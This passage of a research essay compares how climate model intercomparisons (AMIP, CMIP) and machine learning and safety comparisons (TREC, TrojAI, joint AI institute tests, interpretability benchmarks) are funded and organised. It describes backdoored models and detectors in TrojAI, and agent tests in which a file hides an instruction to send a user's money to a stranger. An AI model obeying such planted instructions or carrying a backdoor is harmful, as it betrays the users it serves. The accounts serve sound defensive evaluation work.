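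- The first OpenAI Safety Fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. OpenAI (2026) expects a substantial output by the end, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset.

Grants for safety research mostly cover two years or less. Open Philanthropy, one of the field's largest philanthropic funders, expected each project under its 2025 *Request for Proposals* to take six months to two years. The Cooperative AI Foundation set a two-year maximum in *Research Grants 2025*, and the AI Safety Fund allowed at most one year in a cybersecurity call.

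The largest recent public scheme, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, is more flexible. The institute runs it with other governments, companies and charities, and its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. The scheme sets no standard project length, but *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says that grantees are normally paid monthly, after reporting on milestones. An agreed protocol could serve as a milestone. Repeating an existing comparison would be harder to fund, because the institute scores proposals partly on whether they go beyond incremental improvements. The institute also says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

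### A comparison that starts in January

Suppose ten groups start a comparison in January 2026. They take six months to agree on the protocol, six to run their methods and six to analyse the results.

| Conference deadline | What the groups are doing |
|---|---|
| ICML, January 2026 | Starting to discuss the protocol |
| NeurIPS, May 2026 | Still discussing it |
| ICLR, September 2026 | Running their methods |
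| ICML, January 2027 | Starting the analysis |
| NeurIPS, probably May 2027 | Finishing the analysis |
| ICLR, probably September 2027 | Submitting the paper |

Five deadlines pass before the groups finish at the end of June 2027. If ICLR keeps to its current schedule, they will learn its decision in about December 2027, nearly two years after they started. They could submit to TMLR sooner, in July.

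Each participant gives up about one paper rather than five. In the ten-group example, joining takes three months of one researcher's work, roughly the gap between two deadlines, and that researcher can write method papers during the other fifteen months. The greater problem is that the credit may come too late.

Whether a student gets credit for the comparison before the degree ends depends on when it starts. A student who joins at a random point in a 5.7-year PhD has about a 65% chance of getting the credit in time, compared with 85% for a method paper that takes ten months from start to decision. If only credit that arrives in time counts, the one month's worth of credit in the example falls to about 0.65 months' worth. The group would then have to be 94% sure, instead of 80%, that exactly five others will join.

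A postdoc on a two-year contract who joins a comparison a few months after arriving will get no credit for it before leaving. If the group counts only that person's credit, joining sets the group back the full three months, which is more than the 2.5 months it could save. The King's College postdoc who started in May 2026 could finish a new 18-month comparison on the last day of the contract, but would get a conference's decision only after leaving.

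Fellowships are too short to cover such a project from start to finish. A fellow who joined for four months in January 2026 would leave two months before the groups had a protocol. Even a 12-week MATS fellowship with a 12-month extension is about three months too short. A fellow could run one group's method once the protocol exists, since that takes only about three months, but the paper would be accepted more than a year later. OpenAI's fellows also need to produce some output by February.

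A tenured professor can wait two years for results and stays long enough to benefit from them. But professors rely on students and postdocs to run the experiments, so the person who can commit to a project that long is often not the one who would do the work. The professor may also need a second grant if the first covers only a year.

The organisers could get some credit earlier by publishing the protocol separately. If the groups agreed on it by June 2026, they could submit a paper to ICLR in September and get a decision in December, less than a year after they started. Splitting the results into several papers is harder. AMIP's outputs supported 26 subprojects, but ICML treats simultaneous submissions with overlapping authors as prior work for one another, and may reject one if another makes it too incremental. Ten groups with several papers would have to submit them to different conferences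 or make sure each had a substantial finding of its own.

### Whether the calendar changes what researchers choose

These dates show that a long comparison can be awkward for someone in a short-term job, but not that anyone has turned down a comparison for that reason.

Researchers have career reasons to publish often. ICLR's organisers write that as jobs become more competitive, even established researchers feel pressure to use AI tools to publish far more than reviewers can handle. King's College London lists a strong publication record as essential for a postdoc, although a hiring committee could prefer two thorough papers to six quick ones.

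None of this evidence isolates the effect of deadlines or contract lengths. Machine learning projects may be short because many experiments take only days, or because researchers expect their ideas to go out of date. People who like quick projects may also be more likely to apply for a ten-week fellowship. Hill and Stein's work on protein structures comes closer to a causal test, since researchers hurried more when expected citations were higher, but they were racing rival teams rather than a conference deadline.

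Researchers could avoid fixed deadlines by submitting their comparisons to TMLR, but they seldom do, so the months of work before submission, or the low credit afterward, probably matter more than the deadlines.

ICLR may soon provide better evidence, because its organisers plan to share data on the results of changes they have made for 2027. The call for papers asks experienced authors above all for "your slow science", rather than the kind of project they might have submitted five years ago and can now finish in half the time. ICLR has also limited each author to 20 papers, but fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded that number the year before, so the limit is too loose to change most people's plans. The limit of one paper for teams without a qualified reviewer is much tighter, and might lead newcomers to put more work into each submission. But if employers keep counting papers, authors who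 choose slower projects may still be at a disadvantage when they look for a job.

Employers can also design jobs around long shared projects. The Kempner Institute's *Postdoctoral AI Researchers*, at Harvard, describes one-year posts that can be renewed for up to three. The posts focus more on large collaborative projects than on independent research, and the institute accepts substantial open-source contributions in place of papers in leading venues. A postdoc whose contract was renewed could reasonably spend part of two years on a comparison.

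Short terms are a real obstacle for fellows and many postdocs, but less of one for PhD students, who have time for a two-year project if they start early.

### Models that are out of date before the results appear

Perhaps researchers are right to avoid slow comparisons. Open Philanthropy predicted that developers might release the most capable AI system in history several times in 2025, a few weeks or months apart. If ten groups chose their models in January 2026 and reported in June 2027, they would probably describe systems that most people had stopped using. In that case, short projects are a sensible response to a fast-moving field, and giving more credit for comparisons would reward outdated results.

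But a protocol can outlast the models tested under it. Climate scientists have repeated the AMIP experiment with each new generation of models. Safety researchers could do something similar with probes, which are small classifiers that check a language model's internal activity for signs of, say, deception. The protocol would fix the test conversations, the definition of deception, the acceptable false-alarm rate and the format of the results. When a new open model came out, each group would train its probe on that model and add the results to the same archive.

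Later rounds would also be quicker because the groups would already have a protocol. A second round would take at most 12 months instead of 18, and less if they could reuse the analysis software or have agents do the runs. If one probe ranked first on three successive generations of models, that would be better evidence of how it would do on the fourth than a quick test on a single model. Methods often outlast models anyway, as AdamW has.

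This reply works less well when the test goes out of date. Once every method scores close to 100%, or the test conversations have ended up in the models' training data, the organisers have to write new conversations, and the new scores aren't directly comparable with the old. A new generation of systems may also need a different kind of test, since conversations written for a chatbot are of little use for testing an agent that works alone for hours. And outsiders can't use probes on a commercial model unless the company gives them access to the model's internal activity.

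Optimizer rankings can also change as models grow. In Wen and colleagues' tests, Muon's lead over AdamW shrank with model size. An archive of results on small models might therefore mislead someone choosing an optimizer for a much larger one, even if every round followed the protocol.

Researchers also can't put new questions to a commercial model after the company withdraws it, though they can rescore any answers they kept. A protocol lasts only if someone maintains it, which is difficult when the fellows who ran the first round left after four months and reviewers see the second round as a repeat.

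Some decisions can't wait even for a fast second round. A company that plans to release a model next month needs tests of that model now. A coordinated comparison could help it choose which tests to trust, but only if others had started the work a year or two earlier.

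## How climate model comparison is paid for

Nearly all the world's major climate modelling groups have joined AMIP or its successor CMIP, and many have taken part in successive phases. Climate scientists need publications, grants and jobs just as machine learning researchers do, so something must have made joining worthwhile. Public funding is the obvious candidate, since governments have paid for the computers, the archive and the scientists' time, though they funded some parts of the work much more readily than others.

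### From scattered comparisons to AMIP

Weather forecasters began comparing their models before climate scientists did. From the early 1970s, an international committee, the Working Group on Numerical Experimentation, organised tests in which several models forecast the same weather. Gates (1992), in *AMIP*, says scientists ran fewer such tests for climate because the simulations needed more computing and nobody had a clear experimental strategy. They needed more computing because a climate model has to simulate years before its averages mean much, while a forecast covers a few days.

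The climate comparisons of the 1980s were mostly small and separate. In 1984 Potter and Gates compared how two atmospheric models responded to the seasons. Another project, begun in 1982, compared only the parts of models that calculate radiation. For a cloudless sky, the results differed by 30 to 70 watts per square metre, which Durack and colleagues call enormous. A third project, FANGIO, investigated why models disagreed about how much the planet would warm, and traced most of the disagreement to clouds. It included 19 model configurations but required little data from each, mainly global averages from a simulation held in permanent July conditions.

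According to Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues, the scientific committee of the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), an international body that coordinates climate research, then called for a systematic comparison of atmospheric models. The comparison would take a lot of computing, so the committee, with Gates in the lead, persuaded the US Department of Energy to provide computers at its Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The department founded PCMDI there in 1989, and the committee endorsed AMIP a year later.

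The department had its own reasons to pay for comparison. A government that wants to know how far it can trust climate models in general learns little from another group's account of its own model. The department had started a research plan on carbon dioxide and climate in the early 1980s, and the reports it commissioned had stressed how uncertain the atmospheric models were. It had also initiated FANGIO.

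PCMDI offered each group free computer time and paid for one of its members to visit Livermore. According to Durack and colleagues, the computer time attracted 12 international groups, and many participants had never had the chance to run their model for more than one annual cycle, while AMIP required ten. In its 1996 introduction to the project, PCMDI wrote that the department's funding had allowed many groups to take part that "would otherwise lack the necessary resources".

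Sources disagree about how many took part. Durack and colleagues count 27 model configurations in addition to the 12 groups, Gates counted more than 30 groups in a text updated in 1997, and Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues give 31 by 1995. The 12 may be the groups that used the Livermore computers. If so, more than half of the participants got their computing time elsewhere, and the department got a nearly complete comparison by subsidising a minority. Similarly, a funder in the ten-group example needs to pay only six groups.

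AMIP was easy to join in other ways. Gates and the other organisers let each group choose its own land-surface representation and starting conditions. When outside scientists proposed a study of the AMIP data, the organisers asked each group whether it would release its output, so a group could take part without agreeing in advance to every possible critique of its model.

The money, the simple protocol and the WCRP's endorsement all came at about the same time, so it's impossible to say how many groups would have joined for any one of them alone. The best evidence that the money mattered is that many groups had been unable to run such long simulations before.

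### Longer phases and bigger requests

AMIP asked for one experiment. Durack and colleagues record how much the requests grew in later phases:

| Phase | Planning began | Operations began | Experiments | Variables requested | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIP1 | 1989 | 1989 | 1 | 32 | about 1 gigabyte |
| CMIP1 | 1995 | 1996 | 1 | 23 | about 1 gigabyte |
| CMIP2 and CMIP2+ | 1997 | 1999 | 2 | 28 | about 500 gigabytes |
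| CMIP3 | 2003 | 2004 | 12 | 143 | 39 terabytes |
| CMIP5 | 2008 | 2011 | 37 | 986 | 1.5 petabytes |
| CMIP6 | 2013 | 2018 | 322 | 2,062 | over 16 petabytes |

(There was no formal CMIP4. The organisers skipped the number so that CMIP5 would match the fifth report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, or IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate science for governments.)

The last three CMIP phases started seven years apart, and CMIP6 took five years to go from first plans to first data. A postdoc who helped plan it would probably have changed jobs at least once before anyone could download a result. A phase this long needs lasting institutions with funding throughout.

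### Who pays for each part

CMIP has three layers, and each has had different funders:

| Layer | Work | Who has paid |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling centres | Building the models and running the experiments | National governments |
| Standards and archive | File formats, software, storage and downloads | Mainly US and European public funders, with much unpaid work |
| Coordination | Designing the protocol, consulting the groups, planning | Mostly volunteers, with a funded office since 2022 |

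The first layer is by far the most expensive. The World Meteorological Organization's *WMO Support to IPCC and Climate Science* (2019) quotes a 2018 review of the WCRP that valued national investments in CMIP6 at over US$3 billion and called this a conservative estimate. That is roughly $60 million for each of the 49 modelling groups that Durack and colleagues count. The estimate includes supercomputing and scientists' time developing and running the models and designing the experiments. Governments would have paid for most of the model development anyway, so the added cost of comparing the models must be much lower than $3 billion.

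The early phases relied on PCMDI for the second layer. Groups sent their output to Livermore on hard drives or over the internet, and PCMDI converted it to a single format. From CMIP3 on, the groups had to convert their own output, and PCMDI wrote software to help them. The software was also a subsidy, because it reduced the work of joining.

By 2008 PCMDI could not handle the expected data and users alone. It signed an agreement with a British and a German data centre to build a shared archive, the Earth System Grid Federation, which grew to 30 sites. The Department of Energy paid for much of the American work. A European consortium, set up with European Commission support, coordinated 30 institutions in 15 countries from 2009 to 2023. But when planning for CMIP6 began in 2013, the developers did not expect anyone to fund the archive as a reliable, permanent service.

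Some of the less attractive jobs went badly. The system for describing the CMIP5 models arrived late and was so complex that its maintainers had to enter much of the information themselves. Its replacement for CMIP6 was late too. Fewer than a quarter of the CMIP6 groups used a service for reporting errors in their data. Durack and colleagues attribute this to the service being voluntary and the data managers lacking time.

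The third layer had no dedicated office for most of CMIP's history. In May 2019 Catherine Senior, who co-chaired the working group responsible for CMIP, reported in a presentation to the WCRP's scientific committee that volunteers were delivering CMIP's essential infrastructure in "often unfunded effort" (Senior 2019, *CMIP plans*). Later that month the World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, told its members that the volunteer system was "not sustainable". According to the WCRP, the agency's congress approved a resolution in June asking members for money, technical help and institutional support.

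The European Space Agency (ESA) eventually paid for an office, which opened in Harwell, in the UK, on 1 March 2022 with what ESA called five years of initial funding. SpaceNews reports that HE Space, the company that staffs the office, won a five-year contract worth €4 million (then $4.6 million). That is about 0.15% of the estimated national investment in CMIP6.

Such a small sum seems to have taken so long to find because governments have a free-rider problem of their own. A national model belongs to the country that pays for it, while a coordinating office helps every country about equally, including those that contribute nothing. Senior also warned that central support must not take control of nationally funded work, because the centres "fund and deliver all of the data". This concern may have made a large central budget less attractive to the scientists as well.

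The CMIP office's first five years of funding run out in early 2027. CORDEX (2026), the WCRP's programme for regional climate modelling, announced in June that its project office would join the CMIP office at ESA's site, which suggests that ESA intends to keep supporting the CMIP office.

### What a centre gains by joining

Free computing can explain why some groups joined AMIP, but later participants mostly used their own governments' computers. The number of modelling groups still rose from 26 in CMIP5 to 49 in CMIP6, so they must have expected something in return for taking part.

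One benefit is that outsiders examine a centre's model for free. In CMIP3, users reported errors that revealed a serious bug in one centre's model, and the organisers withdrew all of its simulations. Durack and colleagues report more than 460 recorded problems in CMIP6 data, and the responsible groups have resolved over half of them. A model gets this scrutiny only if its builders submit its output, so centres can't free-ride.

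The data are a weaker reason to join. Harvey (2026), in *Trump cuts threaten US role in global climate modeling*, reports that American groups contributed about 1 petabyte of data to CMIP's last major phase and gained access to about 15 petabytes, which Harvey presents as a large return on the country's investment. But the data are open, so a country that contributed nothing would have had access to the other groups' data too. The exchange benefits the centres as a whole but gives no single centre a reason to do its share. Hosting one of the main copies of the archive does give the US quick access to all the data and influence over how other countries format theirs.

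A place in the IPCC's reports matters more. Governments use these reports in climate negotiations, and the reports rely heavily on CMIP. Four of the seven figures in the 2007 report's summary for policymakers used CMIP results. Durack and colleagues write that the IPCC process partly motivated groups to take part in CMIP. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues describe each phase of CMIP as an international rendezvous, where every group needed the latest version of its model ready if it wanted a voice. A national centre whose model was missing would probably have to explain its absence at home.

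CMIP also produces many citations. *Towards provision of regularly updated climate data* (Hewitt, Flato and colleagues, 2025) reports over 10,000 on Google Scholar for the paper that describes the design of CMIP6. Few method papers in any field are cited as often. But those citations go to the paper's seven authors, who do not include most of the people who ran the models.

After CMIP5, the modelling groups mainly asked for a way to get credit for their data. A German data centre responded by giving CMIP6 data sets permanent identifiers that other scientists could cite. By the end of 2024, it had issued 2,727 identifiers, and scientists had cited them more than 6,700 times, an average of about 2.5 times each. The paper describing CMIP6's design had about as many citations as all the data sets combined.

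In *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (2025), Dunne, Hewitt and other organisers of the current phase write that modellers carry most of the burden, while other people get the credit for analysing the results. The modelling centres had reasons other than credit to take part, and governments paid their staff whether or not the work led to papers.

### The burden on the centres

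Even publicly funded centres sometimes found the requests too demanding. CMIP2+, announced in 2000, asked groups for many more variables and, where possible, daily data. According to Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues, it collected only 12 complete sets of output and wasn't finished in time for the IPCC's next report.

CMIP5 caused the opposite problem, because groups felt obliged to run every experiment. Doing so took so much computing and staff time that it blocked other research at the modelling centres, and the IPCC's deadlines added to the pressure.

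The CMIP6 organisers required each group to run only a small core of experiments. Groups could then choose from specialised comparisons on subjects such as clouds, ice sheets and volcanic eruptions. The organisers approved a specialised comparison only if at least eight groups had committed to running it. In effect, they collected conditional promises, as an organiser could in the ten-group example.

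The rule made individual comparisons safer to join, but scientists kept proposing experiments until there were 322. Two groups or fewer provided 562 of the 2,062 variables that CMIP6 requested, and no group provided 185 of those 562. Just 16 of the experiments accounted for about 90% of the downloads. Downloads are a crude measure of value, since an experiment can answer an important question for a handful of specialists. The list may have grown so long because the scientists who ask for an experiment don't have to pay for running it.

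Hewitt and colleagues report that when the organisers consulted the modelling community after CMIP6, the centres said they could not sustain the previous approach. Durack and colleagues mention a concern that, because CMIP is useful to people outside research, it is taking money that could pay for better models and more original work.

### A critique from 280 papers

Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues raise the more basic objection that CMIP may have made climate research more efficient without making it better at explaining the climate. They used titles and abstracts to sort 280 papers by purpose, all of which used CMIP5 results and appeared in six leading journals between 2012 and 2018. Some papers had more than one purpose: 125 explored future climate change, 86 compared the models with observations, and 98 tried to interpret what the models did.

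None of the 98 studies examined the details of the models' parameterisations, the simplified formulas that stand in for processes such as cloud formation that a model can't simulate directly. Most looked for correlations among the models' outputs. One investigated why models disagree about future tropical rainfall without considering how each model calculates rain. Most people who analyse CMIP's open data had no part in building the models and often treat them as black boxes.

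This matters because AMIP's founders hoped to learn why models fail and then improve them. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that modellers almost never use CMIP results in this way. Their sample of 280 published papers is much better evidence about the people who use the data than about the people who build the models, because a modelling centre that learns of an error from outside users can fix it without writing a paper about it. This may have happened with some of the problems reported in CMIP6.

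Papers that compare models with observations have a problem familiar from machine learning, because modellers tune their models by adjusting poorly known numbers until the results look right. For instance, they can correct the planet's energy balance by changing how fast ice crystals fall. A model can therefore match the observations because two errors cancel out, and the match is especially weak evidence if the modellers tuned it on the same data. AMIP's rules covered the inputs and outputs but left this tuning to each group.

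Agreement between models can be misleading too. Groups join CMIP voluntarily, so nobody has chosen the models to represent the full range of possible climates, and many of the models share code and ideas. Some scientists treat the spread of CMIP results as a lower limit on the real uncertainty.

CMIP may also have narrowed climate modelling research. Each phase centres on the largest and most detailed models, so groups have had to keep those up to date at the expense of simpler ones, which can be easier to understand. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues don't show how much work on simpler models groups would have done without CMIP, and CMIP6 did include a related project to compare such models. Still, a funder who makes one kind of comparison very attractive is likely to draw researchers away from some other work.

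### A smaller seventh phase

The organisers, Dunne and colleagues, published the design of CMIP7 in October 2025. It keeps a mandatory core of basic experiments and adds an optional set called the Assessment Fast Track, meant to provide results in time for the next IPCC report. Specialised comparisons continue but no longer have to follow one timetable. The organisers intend these changes to reduce the work of running simulations and preparing data.

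Hewitt and colleagues want to go further and separate CMIP's research from its role as a public service. Governments, companies and climate services mostly want simulations of the recent past and projections of the future at regular intervals. Under the proposal, modelling centres would update the simulations every year and the projections every five years, and researchers would run other experiments when they had a question to answer. The service would need its own steady funding, which it doesn't yet have.

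### The American cuts

The US paid for the start of AMIP and has led much of the work since. Federal spending on research into global environmental change grew from about $1 billion in 1990 to a peak of $4.3 billion in 2023, according to The New Republic's *Trump Is Attacking Climate Science. Scientists Are Fighting Back*. In 2025 the second Trump administration began canceling grants and contracts and laying off staff.

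Four American groups usually take part in CMIP. Harvey described their position in March 2026:

| Group | Plans for CMIP7 | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency) | Intended to take part | NOAA lost more than 2,000 employees in 2025, including some modelling experts |
| Goddard Institute for Space Studies (NASA) | NASA confirmed that its scientists would be represented | The White House was withholding money for NASA's science missions |
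| National Center for Atmospheric Research | Operating as normal while it waited for guidance | The White House had announced in December that it intended to dismantle the centre |
| Department of Energy | Unclear | Livermore could not answer questions in time for the article |

It was also unclear whether the Department of Energy would keep storing CMIP data and helping to set the standards, as it had since the beginning. Paul Durack, the CMIP history's lead author, had left Livermore and was working for a government department in Western Australia. He told Harvey that American leadership in CMIP was already "quite diminished".

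The US has also moved to leave institutions that use CMIP's results. In January 2026 President Trump announced that the country would leave 66 international bodies, including the IPCC (El Financiero, *‘El mayor desafío climático’*, 2026). The IPCC does not run CMIP, so American groups can still take part. But if the government that funds them no longer values a place in the IPCC's reports, they have lost one of the main reasons to take part.

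Conditions were still unsettled in the autumn. In September, Schwägerl (2026) reported in *Why Germany is building an ark for US climate data* that scientists in Germany were preparing to transfer large amounts of American climate data to Hamburg because they feared the administration might meddle with it. In November, Sobel (2026), who studies the atmosphere at Columbia University, wrote in *Cuts, evictions, and job losses* that the traditions behind American science, such as generous funding and control by scientists rather than politicians, were under siege. Sobel considers it an open question what will replace them.

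CMIP will probably survive, because no single country now pays for all of it. Dozens of centres outside the US run their own models, British and German data centres hold major parts of the archive, and ESA pays for CMIP's office. If the Department of Energy had withdrawn in 1992, AMIP would have lost its archive, its coordinating staff and many participants' computing. PCMDI shared the archive with other countries because it could no longer manage it alone, but doing so also helps protect CMIP from American politics.

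The loss could still be serious. John Dunne, who works at the NOAA laboratory and co-chairs the panel that oversees CMIP, told Harvey that in the worst case CMIP7 might not improve on CMIP6's results.

### What money bought and what it didn't

A funder could pay for several of CMIP's features in almost any field: computing for groups that can't afford it, staff to write standards and software, a permanent archive and a small office. Past experience suggests that this money makes a difference. Computing time brought groups into AMIP, and work left to volunteers, such as documenting the models and reporting errors, often didn't get done.

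Climate modelling's other advantages are harder to reproduce. Most of the work takes place in a small number of large institutions. Estimates range from "more than 40" centres in around 20 countries (World Meteorological Organization, 2019) to 52 institutions in 26 countries (ESA). The institutions' leaders can negotiate a protocol, and they know they will meet again in the next phase. A centre, unlike a student, can also wait seven years for a result.

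Governments also funded such centres, starting much earlier and spending much more than they did on PCMDI. The US government set up the NOAA laboratory's forerunner in 1955, the National Center for Atmospheric Research in 1960 and the Goddard Institute in 1961. The computer time that the Department of Energy offered for AMIP added a little to what governments had already been spending for decades. The same offer to a field of small, temporary teams might have achieved much less.

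Climate models also change slowly. Hewitt and colleagues note that centres take roughly five years to develop a substantially better one, so the results of a comparison are still useful when they appear. But comparison probably doesn't require models that change slowly. Weather forecasters were comparing their models in the early 1970s, long before AMIP, and could check a forecast within days.

Climate and weather modellers all simulate the same planet, so they can't choose an easier atmosphere on which their own model does better than its rivals. Someone who invents an optimizer can choose the network, the data and the length of training used to test it. Machine learning researchers can remove that freedom by agreeing on a protocol, but they first have to settle which tasks matter.

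Climate scientists can't check a projection for 2100 against observations, so comparing models is one of the few ways to judge how uncertain it is. Governments need that judgement, and no single model can provide it. Someone choosing an optimizer can often try two on a small model and keep the better one, so they have less reason to pay for a comparison of ten.

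## Who paid for the comparisons run in machine learning and safety research

Governments and philanthropists have paid for some comparisons of machine learning methods, including methods meant to make AI safer. Money alone did not determine how many participants these comparisons drew or how long they lasted. Some attracted plenty of participants and continued for as long as they were funded, but others drew few despite the money, or carried on after a sponsor lost interest.

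### Text retrieval since 1992

In the 1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, began paying for tests in which several groups ran their speech recognition systems on the same recordings. In 1990 it asked NIST, the US government's measurement laboratory, to build a collection of about a million documents for research on text search. According to NIST, this was 100 times larger than any other text collection open to the public.

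NIST used the collection to start the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly comparison of search methods. NIST gives every group the same documents and questions. Each group runs its own system and returns the results, and NIST scores them before the groups meet at a workshop. In the first year, 25 groups searched two gigabytes of text. NIST publishes the proceedings and archives past results, so TREC is close to AMIP in form.

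The participants got a test that few of them could have built alone. Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, estimated that each dollar NIST and its partners spent on TREC brought researchers $3 to $5 in benefits. NIST commissioned the study, and the estimate depends on a guess about what researchers would have done without TREC. Even the low end is a higher return than in the ten-group example, where a funder saves the field about two months of work for every month it pays for.

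DARPA still co-sponsored TREC in 2017, but NIST's entry for the 2018 proceedings doesn't mention DARPA. TREC continued, and NIST's *Text Retrieval Conference (TREC)* page has a 2024 call for participants. It probably helped that NIST is a permanent agency with its own text retrieval group, much as PCMDI gave AMIP a permanent home.

### TrojAI

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour someone has deliberately put into a model. For example, an image classifier might recognise road signs correctly but mistake a stop sign for something else when the sign has a small red polygon on it.

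IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, wanted software that could find trojans in models from outside suppliers. In 2019 it announced the TrojAI programme, which ran from 2020 until about the end of 2024. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the programme tested detectors in rounds. For each round, the test staff trained a batch of models, about half of them with trojans. They published some of the models for practice and withheld the rest. Competing teams sent their detectors to NIST as packaged programs. NIST ran these on the withheld models, using machines cut off from the internet, and posted the scores on a public leaderboard.

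Four funded teams competed, and four others, including NIST's, built and analysed the tests. Altogether they produced 27 data sets containing 19,264 models, from small image classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. This comparison probably wouldn't have happened without a funder, because a group that wanted to publish its own detector had little reason to train thousands of models for its rivals. The competing teams received research money and a steady supply of test cases, and they published many papers.

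The teams converged on two approaches. One is to look for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, which is fast but works less well on large models. The other is to work backwards to reconstruct the trigger, which was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, a result no team could have discovered alone.

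The strict rules didn't prevent over-tuning. Many detectors worked on an unfamiliar model architecture but not after small changes in how the models had been trained, such as a different learning rate. Reese and colleagues conclude that the teams had put much of their effort into tuning for each round.

Because the detectors were complete programs, the test staff could later check whether they also found trojans that work only some of the time. On question-answering models, most did almost as well as before. In a later round with language models, four detectors had separated clean models from trojaned ones perfectly, but when the trojans were less reliable, the results varied widely and the worst were close to guessing. The language model samples were tiny, with 12 models in each test, but the staff could not have found the problem at all if they had kept only the leaderboard scores.

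Anyone could enter a detector, but Reese and colleagues had hoped for more involvement from other researchers. To enter, a team had to register an institutional contact, package its research code to run unsupervised, and fix problems through a slow cycle of uploads. TREC is easier to join because groups run their systems on their own computers. TrojAI's organisers ruled that out because they wanted automatic detectors, and a team given the withheld models could have inspected them by hand.

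The last TrojAI data set dates from December 2024. Reese and colleagues write that the programme seems to be "ending too soon", though they expect other DARPA and IARPA programmes to continue the work. The data remain useful to people outside the programme. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), for example, presents a new detector and tests it on TrojAI's models. But such reuse preserves only the inputs to TrojAI's protocol.

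### Joint tests by government institutes

In 2024 public AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union formed an international network, according to UK AISI (2026), the British member. Each government pays for its own institute. The staff don't need to get their results accepted at a conference, so academic incentives should matter much less to them.

The network has run three joint tests:

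- The US, the UK and Singapore led a pilot before the first meeting, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* presents as a proof of concept.
- The second test examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names nine participating members.
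- The third, in July 2025, tested agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, again list nine participants.

In the third test, Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity. Singapore's strand used 158 tasks, most of them adapted from seven public benchmarks. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the request was harmless but a file contained a hidden instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. An agent that refused the harmless request also failed. Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and people who knew each of the nine languages checked the judgments.

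The nine participants divided the work rather than each running a separate set of tests. Singapore ran the main tests in its strand, other members translated tasks and checked results, and France and South Korea added variations. Only three members ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

The main aim was to learn how to test agents, and the institutes revised their methods between rounds. The second exercise used one model as a judge, and the third used two so that the institutes could compare the judges. In June 2026 Singapore and South Korea published a test closer to a coordinated comparison. Singapore AISI (2026) reports that the two institutes agreed on the scoring criteria and the main features of the software around the agent, but built their test environments separately to see whether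 that changed the findings.

The network also continued after losing one of its leaders. The US is missing from the lists of participants for the second and third tests, although it hosted a meeting of the network in December 2025, according to NIST (2026). Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that the UK has since become the network's coordinator. Funding from several governments helped the network continue, as it did with CMIP.

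These exercises are useful for judging finished models, but they don't compare alignment techniques. An institute that finds one model safer than another can't tell from the scores alone whether the developer used a better training method, used better data or put in more effort.

### Three benchmarks from early 2025

Researchers compared some safety techniques themselves. Between January and April 2025, three teams released benchmarks for methods that examine or change what happens inside a language model.

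*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 ways of steering a model, or pushing its answers towards a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. One popular way uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Ideally each number stands for one concept, so that increasing the right number steers the model towards that concept.

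Wu and colleagues tested the methods on 500 concepts and two of Google's Gemma models. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (*c*), for following the user's instruction (*i*) and for fluency (*f*). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*).

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. A method therefore can't score well by making the model repeat "bridge" over and over.

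| Method | Average steering score |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a form of fine-tuning | 0.741 |
| LoRA, another form of fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method from the AxBench team | 0.543 |
| Adding the average difference between texts with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.165 |

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (March 2025) trained more than 200 SAEs, using seven designs, and scored them on eight measures. Researchers had mostly judged SAEs by how faithfully they reproduced a model's activity with few non-zero numbers. The Matryoshka design did slightly worse than some rivals on that test but best on five of the eight measures, including some that test whether an SAE keeps separate concepts apart.

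In April, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One of its two tracks compares methods for finding circuits, the parts of a model that do a particular task. To test a circuit, the benchmark replaces the activity everywhere outside it with activity from a different input, then checks whether the model still prefers the right answer. Let *m* be the strength of that preference. The faithfulness of a circuit *C* is

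*f*(*C*) = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)],

where *N* is the whole model and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. If *m* is 5 for the whole model, 1 with everything replaced and 4 for the circuit, then *f* = 0.75.

Earlier papers had used "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some researchers wanted the parts that help a model do the task, while others wanted every part that affects it, including those that make it worse. A circuit without the harmful parts can have *f* above 1, which is good for the first purpose and bad for the second. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two scores. If *C<sub>k</sub>* is the circuit a method finds when it may keep a share *k* of the model's connections, the scores are

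CPR = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *f*(*C<sub>k</sub>*) d*k* and CMD = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> |1 − *f*(*C<sub>k</sub>*)| d*k*.

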